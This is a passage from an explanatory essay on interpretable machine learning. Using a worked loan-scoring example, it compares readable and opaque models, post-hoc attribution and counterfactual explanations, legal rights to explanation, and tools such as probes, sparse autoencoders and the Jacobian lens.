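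Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that noise makes Rashomon sets large. Suppose a complicated model and a simple one disagree about 4% of loan applicants, and the complicated one always picks the likelier outcome. If the likelier outcome happens only 60% of the time, the complicated model is right about 60% of these people and the simple one about 40%. The difference in accuracy across all applicants is 20% of 4%, or 0.8 percentage points. Without noise, the complicated model would be right about all of the disputed applicants, and the difference would be 4 points. If the Rashomon set includes models within one point of the best accuracy, and the complicated model is the best, the simple model is in the set only in the noisy case.

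This makes a good simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data as a rough check. If they score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large.

The same abundance of equally accurate models caused the problem with underspecified training, where copies of a model that scored the same on one test behaved differently on another. Breiman concluded that nobody could tell which model described nature. Rudin sees the abundance as a freedom, because an expert can choose among the models. A bank, for example, could pick one that doesn't use postcodes.

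### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful tests. It compares 16 methods on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. One of the methods is the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves, and its maps for pairs of inputs, from many small trees. Another is LightGBM, which also adds up many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, but lets a tree combine any number of inputs. The methods are rated as in chess, so a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss.

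| Method, after tuning | Rating | Expected wins against LightGBM | How far the best method cut its error, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1450 | – | 9% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1236 | 23% | 15% |
| Random forest | 1150 | 15% | 16% |
| Linear model | 882 | 4% | 31% |

The explainable boosting machine did better than the random forest, so the grades Breiman gave to readable and opaque models are out of date. But LightGBM should still beat the explainable boosting machine on about three datasets in four. The last column suggests that the gap in error between the explainable boosting machine and the best method is usually moderate. Where the former has an error of 0.20, the latter might have 0.17. The gap is far larger for linear models, which fits Rudin's view that Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and readability partly because the simple models he considered were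 too simple.

Newer opaque models have complicated Rudin's case. She wrote in 2025 that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, and that they can't. Loan default is a noisy problem, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of default data. The best average results came from TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, two neural networks already trained on large collections of tables, many of them artificial. Their lead was largest when there were few borrowers or few defaults to learn from. Rudin's claim that such networks can't make a dent in these problems now looks too strong, although a good average doesn't show that the gain over a readable model is large on any one portfolio.

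These networks are also unusually hard to explain. The bank feeds its table of past borrowers and the new applicant's record into a network it has not trained on its own data, and a single forward pass produces her score. Any past borrower's record could therefore be part of her inference path. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using these networks for a smaller task, picking the pairs of inputs that a readable additive model should include.

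Those pairs can matter a great deal. On three artificial datasets in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), plain additive models explained 48% to 73% of the variation in the outcome, and adding pairs raised this to 71% to 98%. A third design, which uses different curves for different groups of cases, explained at least 96% on all three. But on ten real classification tasks, boosted trees were clearly more accurate than this design on four, about level on five and worse on one.

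The pairs also make a model harder to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the contour maps in such models are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a simple bell shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. Part of the explainable boosting machine's good rating may therefore depend on maps that few people could use.

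A bank can't look up which readable model to use, either. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best. For yes-or-no outcomes there was no stable ranking, so the bank would have to try several methods on its own data. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate readable ones are, which would at least show how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using a readable model.

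Philosophers disagree about whether the remaining gap forces a moral choice. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say that a real trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be met and a hard choice between options that are each better in some respect. They argue that once people specify where and why they will use a model, either one model will meet both aims or one option will be clearly better purely as a way of getting at the truth.

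That is convincing when a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, and perhaps for a weather forecast. It is less convincing for a bank whose readable model makes 100 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants. The bank's purpose is clear, but someone still has to weigh those 100 mistakes against every applicant's ability to check and dispute the reasons, which is partly a question of fairness.

### Images, speech and language

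Rudin accepts that deep networks have major advantages with images and speech. An additive model of a photograph would give each pixel's brightness its own effect, regardless of the other pixels. If a cat moved slightly to the left, its outline would fall on different pixels, and the effects learned for its old position would no longer apply. A short list of rules about pixels would fail for the same reason.

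Her 2025 explanation is that these problems have little noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so accuracy can keep rising as models improve. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because predicting from a mammogram which healthy women will later develop cancer is a noisy problem, and its inputs are still pixels. The Rashomon argument also requires simple functions that come close to the complicated ones, and nobody has found a short list of rules about raw pixels that comes close.

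Rudin and her colleagues have made some image networks partly readable. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of its training photographs, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. A user can see which parts matched, and those matches determine the answer. But a deep network still calculates how similar two throats are, and that calculation is as hard to follow as before.

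Readable models are even harder to build for open-ended language, because a chatbot has neither a short list of meaningful inputs nor a fixed set of answers. The remaining option is to simplify the network itself.

### A language model with most of its weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 weights were nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

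The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while every other unit was frozen at its average value. When they froze the circuit instead and left the rest running, performance collapsed. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

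The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model writes.

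Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging that signal over all the preceding text. Two brackets average 0.2 over 10 word fragments but only 0.02 over 100, so Gao and colleagues expected the model to fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the researchers had found something real.

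These more readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, so a higher parameter count does not always make a network harder to follow. But the team had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the largest language models have many thousands of times more.

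The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They hope to learn from sparse models what to look for in ordinary networks, but do not expect sparse models to replace the leading ones. They have begun training sparse models whose activations can be translated into those of an existing dense model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model.

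### Whether people catch the errors of a model they can read

A readable model is only useful if people use what they read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

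People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-fact model as a black box, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than the same one with a single bathroom, which was far too high. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000 figure, corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

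The researchers suspected that the formula was distracting people from the apartment. In a third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's errors better than before. In the fourth, a note pointed out that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

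These participants were not experts, and they judged one apartment at a time. The researchers who caught the asthma rule were examining a whole model before any hospital relied on it, a different task that these experiments did not test. A bank could separate the two tasks. An analyst would study the formula before the bank adopted it, and a loan officer would judge an unusual application herself before looking at the score.

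## Naming the inputs that decided a case

An organisation that keeps a model nobody can read often relies on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made a decision. The most common kind names the inputs that mattered but leaves out the steps between input and output. The refused loan applicant might receive a note that reads "income +4, debt −7". Each number is an attribution, a score for how much one input contributed to the output. The note leaves out the surplus and the 20,000 threshold on debt. A program can produce it without any information about either, by running the network on different inputs and comparing the outputs.

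### Shapley values and the choice of comparison

To measure what an input contributed, a method has to compare the applicant with somebody else, called the baseline. Shapley attribution starts with the baseline's inputs and replaces them with the applicant's, one at a time. An input's attribution is the change in the score when it is replaced, averaged over every possible order. The method is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

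Suppose the baseline is someone who earns 20,000 and owes 10,000, whose score of 2 is just enough for a loan. Changing the income to 50,000 first raises the score to 8, a gain of 6, and changing the debt to 30,000 then lowers it to 1, a loss of 7. If the debt changes first, the score falls from 2 to −3, a loss of 5, and the change in income then raises it to 1, a gain of 4. The average effects are +5 for income and −6 for debt, which add up to −1, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

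Seven inputs give 128 combinations to run, but a hundred give more than 10^30, so programs for models with many inputs run only a sample and estimate the rest.

For the next two baselines the order of swapping makes no difference, but the choice of baseline changes the explanation completely:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline's score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 30,000, owes 10,000 | 4 | +4 | −7 |
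| Earns 60,000, owes 30,000 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The bank would approve both of these people. Compared with the one who owes 10,000, the refused applicant has a good income but too much debt. Compared with the one who earns 60,000, she has too little income, and her debt plays no part because both owe the same. Both calculations are correct, so if a note explaining the refusal leaves out the baseline, she can't tell which comparison it describes.

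SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley attribution, usually averages over many baselines from the training data. If the two people in the table were the whole dataset, SHAP would give +1 for income and −3.5 for debt, which matches neither comparison. A bank could therefore change the stated reason for a refusal by choosing a different comparison group, even if the model and the application stayed the same.

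### Slopes and local approximations

Other methods measure how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's own figures. The gradient gives the slope of the score with respect to each input. At an income of 50,000 and a debt of 30,000, the score rises by two points for each further 10,000 of income and falls by five for each further 10,000 of debt. For a photograph, the same calculation gives one slope per pixel, and the slopes can be shown over the picture as a heatmap, or saliency map. The slope at a single point can be erratic, so SmoothGrad averages the slopes over many slightly altered copies of the input.

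Two variants turn slopes into contributions. "Gradient × input" multiplies each input's slope by its value. Integrated gradients averages each input's slope along the straight line from a baseline, often all zeros, to the case, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input's value and its baseline value.

LIME needs no access to the network's internals. It makes up cases close to the real one, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes this formula as a linear equation that approximates the original model under limited circumstances, with weights that show which inputs mattered most there. The result depends on how close the made-up cases are to the real one. For tiny changes to the applicant's debt, the fitted slope is −5. A straight line fitted to her scores at debts of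 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 has a slope of −4.4, although the network's true slope in that range is always either −2 or −5.

These methods can disagree even about the loan network. The table uses a baseline of zero income and zero debt where a method needs one:

| Method | Income | Debt | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +2 | −5 | debt |
| Gradient × input | +10 | −15 | debt |
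| Integrated gradients | +10 | −9 | income |
| Shapley | +7 | −6 | income |

All four rows are correct calculations on the same nine parameters. The gradient predicts the effect of a small change, while the Shapley values divide up the difference in the network's output between this applicant and one with nothing. The two methods that share a baseline still give different numbers because Shapley attribution also runs the network on a hypothetical person with a debt of 30,000 and no income. That combination is not on the straight line the other method follows.

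### Six methods on the same predictions

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their work. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when the methods named different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

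The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a seven-input network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and an estimate of Shapley values scored whole regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

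On the criminal records, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by the size of the input or its distance from a baseline. Some of the apparent disagreement about the model is therefore a difference in what the methods measure, but knowing this does little to help an analyst who has to put one reason in a letter.

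Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They picked the Shapley estimate 67% of the time when it was one of the two, compared with 7% for gradient × input. Many preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and about a third of the answers appealed to intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here because an explanation that correctly exposed something like the asthma rule would look wrong. Of the 14 who said they met such conflicts in their own work, seven had a personal rule for choosing, five had no way to decide, and only two tried to measure how well each explanation matched the model.

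*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This could help if it produces a model whose slopes change less from place to place. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so the applicant could not conclude from agreement alone that the stated reason is right.

Correlated inputs cause a further problem. If income and monthly rent carry almost the same information about borrowers, one training run may produce a network that relies mostly on income, and another may produce an equally accurate one that relies mostly on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The core of the proof takes four lines, and the proof assistant Lean has checked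 it. The two networks rely on income and rent in opposite orders, so any single ranking must misdescribe one network or leave the two inputs tied. The result matters most to someone who wants to know what predicts default in general. The applicant faced only one network, so a faithful ranking can exist for her, though it may change when the bank retrains.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

A refused applicant will probably read "income +2" to mean that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this reading is unreliable for a large class of attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

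The methods in this class have two properties that people usually regard as strengths. They are "complete", meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

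Even when a model has only one input, an attribution may not show how changing that input would affect the score. Suppose two banks score people on income alone, and the baseline is someone who earns 30,000 and scores 0. At the first bank, the score rises by one point for each further 10,000, so an applicant who earns 50,000 scores 2. At the second, the score rises by two points per 10,000 up to an income of 45,000, where it reaches 3, and then falls at the same rate, so the same applicant also scores 2. Completeness requires income, as the only input, to account for the whole difference from the baseline, so its attribution is +2 at both banks. Yet a small pay increase would improve her score at the first bank and lower it at the second.

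The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. It assumes that the model could be any member of a family that includes functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can be, and that the baseline includes some cases outside the small range the user is asking about. Every attribution is then compatible with every local behaviour, so the same number could come from a model in which raising the input helps or from one in which it hurts. A user who sees only the attribution has no rule guaranteed to beat a coin toss across the whole family. The same is true when judging whether a model reacts to an input at all, so an attribution of zero does not show that a network ignores postcodes.

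The proof lets an adversary choose the model, and training might produce better-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined models that no adversary had chosen. In a very simple family of randomly drawn one-input curves, the attribution with certain baselines had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of which concerned credit approval. For 20 cases from each, they tested how well attributions predicted whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output reacted strongly to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tables of data but were close to guessing on the three sets of images.

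The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns single pixels, while a doctor reads a heatmap by regions. The results for tables are more troubling for a bank, because they concern the kinds of data and questions that matter to an applicant.

Attributions still have several uses despite the theorem. If the model is a plain weighted sum, they show how it responds to a change. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, which is why the slope of −5 correctly predicts that the applicant would gain a point by owing 2,000 less. A Shapley value still correctly describes the comparison it was calculated from. Anyone with access to the model can also skip the attribution and run the model on the changed inputs.

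Testing a model by running it takes little computation if the question is narrow. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and a user wants to know whether moving one input by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. Five random trials would detect such a shift about 92% of the time, with no false alarms, according to the formula of Bilodeau and colleagues. When ten inputs may have to move together, the number of trials rises to roughly 20,000. A small credit model could perhaps run these in a few seconds, but the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach cannot cover every combination of pixels in an X-ray.

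### Changes that would have reversed the decision

A counterfactual explanation reports a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. As long as the applicant's debt is above 20,000 and below her income, the loan network reduces to one line:

score = 2·income − 5·debt + 6

with both figures in tens of thousands. Approval requires a score of 2. If her income stays the same, her debt can be at most the 28,000 already worked out. If her debt stays at 30,000, her income must be at least 55,000. An income of 52,500 with a debt of 29,000 would also be enough.

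These statements need no baseline, and the bank can confirm each one with a single forward pass. They also show the applicant what she could change. But the network accepts endless combinations of inputs, so somebody has to choose which to tell her. The smallest change on paper may be impossible for her, such as being ten years older, and a program that ignores this might still recommend it. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change can also take too long in a large network.

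A true counterfactual can still mislead. In the network that folds income in half ten times, the decision flips about once for every thousandth of the scale, so an applicant who slightly overshot the advised income could be refused again. If the bank's model also used her postcode, "owe 2,000 less" would still be correct, but she would not learn from it that her postcode was used. The counterfactual also applies to only one version of the model, and the bank may have trained another by the time she has repaid the 2,000.

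A counterfactual also does not show that the change would make a loan applicant a safer borrower. If a model uses the number of credit cards she holds, closing one might win her approval without making her any more likely to repay. De Laat raised a related concern in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017), that people who know how a predictive system works can game it. He concluded that only oversight bodies should receive full details, but that individual decisions should still become easier to understand.

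### A defence from medicine

Critics of post-hoc explanations object to the general approach as well as to particular methods. An explanation program computes something different from the original model and sometimes gives different answers, so they call its output a rationalisation. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original.

That argument is too strong, because an explanation can be exact for some cases without covering the rest. The one-line formula for the score matches the loan network perfectly for everyone whose debt is above 20,000 and below their income. It fails for other people, but the applicant does not need it to work for them. Fleisher replies more generally that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that misdescribe their subject, so an explanation model can also give understanding without copying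 the original. The comparison is reasonable, but physicists usually know where an idealisation stops being accurate. A LIME explanation is much less useful if nobody has checked how far from the applicant its formula still holds.

In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) support their case with experimental results as well as arguments from principle. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI system's output alone. The radiologists with heatmaps were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. Hatherley and his co-authors add that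 doctors' own explanations often fail to match how they reached a judgement, yet hospitals rely on those explanations.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies with the opposite result, in which explanations made people defer to a system more, or made people and AI together perform worse than they did without explanations. Methods have even produced reassuring heatmaps for networks that had never been trained. The defenders suggest precautions, such as showing several explanations or having doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's, and conclude only that explanations of this kind are one useful tool among several. The evidence supports that conclusion, provided a hospital tests the particular heatmap with its own doctors.

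But a heatmap can improve a radiologist's work without being faithful to what the network computed. It might direct attention to a part of the lung that deserves a second look. The loan applicant has no image to re-examine, and she will act on the reason itself. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who says he is turning down a proposal for lack of money when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change his decision. Likewise, an applicant who pays off a debt because of an unfaithful explanation may still be refused the loan.

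### What the law asks for

The European Union's top court has considered a case much like hers. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain social and demographic data had received equal weight in her score. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the result behind the refusal. An Austrian court found the explanation inadequate, and a dispute followed over what the firm had to provide.

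In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, so a printout of the whole inference path would fail. It also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

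The Court came close to recommending counterfactuals when it said that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. It left this for the national court to consider, and one counterfactual may not be enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty as letting people understand which of their data the system used and how. A counterfactual such as "owe 2,000 less" covers only one input, so a bank would be more likely to meet this duty if it listed all the inputs and gave several changes that it had tested on the model.

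Attributions fit the European standard less well. A Shapley value identifies an input that affected a comparison with a baseline. It is hard to interpret without the baseline, and even with it, the value may not show how changing the input would affect the result. LIME describes a substitute formula, which is not the procedure "actually applied" unless someone has shown that the two agree for cases close to the applicant's. The firm's statement about equal weights was also a kind of attribution, and the customer could not tell from it how her score was produced.

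The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and rest on the output of certain high-risk systems. Euronews (2025) lists systems that assess loan applications as high-risk. The GDPR provision in the Austrian case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but Article 86 does not require full automation, so it could help an applicant whose file a loan officer also reviewed.

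It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's original *Article 113* set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, which included Article 86. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027, but did not change Article 86. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not apply yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps an old model unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

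American law requires less detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the official commentary on the regulation does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough.

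An accurate attribution can meet that standard, since the law mainly requires the names of the inputs. But the commentary allows different baselines. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. If those who just passed resemble the person who earns 60,000 and owes 30,000, the lender will name income. If applicants in general resemble the person who earns 30,000 and owes 10,000, the lender will name debt. Both letters could be lawful, and she would not learn from either that owing 2,000 less would have got her the loan.

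Counterfactuals also help if she doubts what the bank tells her. A court-appointed expert could enter the changed debt, run the model and see whether it approves the loan, without understanding the network or publishing its formula. For the test to apply to her case, the bank would need to keep the version of the model used to refuse her, along with the data it used.

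## Reading the intermediate steps inside a network

An expert would have to work out what the activations stand for to learn that the bank's model works with a surplus and an excess debt. Running the model on changed applications would not reveal this. The task is harder for a large language model, which produces thousands of activations per layer for every word fragment it reads.

### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To build one for "self-employed", a researcher runs the network on applicants whose employment she knows, saves the activations, and fits a weighted sum that separates the self-employed from everyone else. In the earlier example, where three facts shared two neurons, a good probe would multiply the activations by −0.5 and 0.87, add the results, and output "yes" if the total was above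 0.25. It would be wrong only about applicants for whom all three facts are true, because their activations cancel out.

Probes can also show how early in a network a fact becomes available. *R-lens* trained probes to tell ten famous athletes apart and looked for the earliest layer at which the probes were right at least 99% of the time.

But even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it detects. Suppose the loan network had a third hidden neuron that recorded whether the applicant rents her home, and the last line multiplied that neuron by zero. A probe for renting would always be right, even though renting would never affect a decision.

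A probe can succeed even when the network receives no direct information about the property. The real loan network receives only income and debt. If most of the bank's applicants with a small surplus rent and most of those with a large one own their homes, a probe could predict renting well from the surplus neuron. Testing the probe on renters with a large surplus would expose this mistake. To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. If changing them along the probe's direction leaves the output the same, the network probably wasn't using that direction for this decision.

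Each probe also tests for only one property, which somebody chose in advance. The pneumonia researchers could have trained a probe for asthma once they suspected a problem with it, but they were worried about faults that nobody had thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for features without a list of what to look for. It is a separate, fairly simple network that rebuilds each activation from a large dictionary of directions, using as few of them as possible. If h is the list of activations, d1, d2 and so on are the directions, and f1, f2 and so on are the strengths of the features, which cannot be negative, then:

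rebuilt h = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fn·dn

loss = (distance between h and rebuilt h)² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fn)

Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the strengths, to make this loss small over millions of activations. The number λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes the use of features.

The three facts in two neurons show why the second term is necessary. An applicant with only a student loan produces the activations (1, 0). The autoencoder could rebuild them with one unit of "student loan". It could also use two units of "student loan", one of "self-employed" and one of "moved recently", because the extra units cancel out. Both answers rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second term is λ for the correct answer and 4λ for the other.

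The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every feature. With λ at 0.2, a strength of 1 for "student loan" gives a loss of 0.20, all from the penalty. A strength of 0.9 gives a lower loss of 0.19, with 0.01 from the error and 0.18 from the penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced this problem by separating the choice of features from the estimate of their strengths and applying the penalty only to the choice.

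The directions, or features, come without names, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. For example, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a 2024 version of Claude. When the researchers strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

It has been harder to show that these features are useful. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind once focused on building sparse autoencoders for larger models and studying how they work. In March 2025, the team reported a practical test of the method, which was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*). Classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did worse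 than ordinary probes on the raw activations, even though relying on a few meaningful features might have helped them avoid shortcuts. The team then gave the method a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a larger collection of datasets. The autoencoders sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results.

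Comparing the two methods on labelled examples favours probes, which are trained for exactly that task. The better argument for sparse autoencoders is that they may find something nobody thought to label. The researchers tested this by using the features to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods worked about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they acknowledge that a future version of the method may be more useful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing trained autoencoders with random baselines.

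One likely reason for the poor results is that rebuilding an activation loses information. If the dictionary lacked a direction for "moved recently", its best reconstruction of that fact's activations would be (0, 0), but a probe on the original activations could still detect the fact.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens avoids having to name features by using a model's own vocabulary. A language model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each word fragment in its text. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights, W_U, converts the list into a score for each fragment in the vocabulary. Fragments with higher scores are more likely to come next.

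Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to read the stream at earlier layers. They measured how a tiny change to it there would alter the stream at the end, both at the same position in the text and at all later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over a thousand ordinary texts:

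J = average over texts, positions t and later positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, and h_final(t′) is the stream after the last layer. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J, rescale it, and apply W_U. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later.

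The average matters because the same concept has different effects in different texts. For example, in a question about the number of legs on a spider, a small increase along a direction that stands for "spider" raises the score of "8", so a calculation on that text alone might label the direction "8". If, over a thousand texts, the increase raises the score of "8" by 1 in one text and the score of "spider" by 0.2 in fifty, the average effect is 0.001 on "8" and 0.01 on "spider", so the direction is correctly labeled "spider".

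Two older methods also turn activations into words. The logit lens applies W_U directly to a middle layer, which works well near the end of a network but poorly in earlier layers, where the stream stores information in a different form. The tuned lens fits a formula that predicts the model's final output from the middle layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains that a fitted formula picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, including conclusions the network has not yet computed. A tiny change to the activation triggers much less of the later processing that produces those conclusions, so its effect is closer to what the activation contains now.

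### Swapping a silent step

The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens at the middle layers. The researchers then measured how far the activations pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

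They repeated this on 50 questions, each with a known intermediate step that the model doesn't state, and replaced that step with a random one from the same category. The swap made the answer that fit the replacement the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. If the concept swap worked only by changing the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

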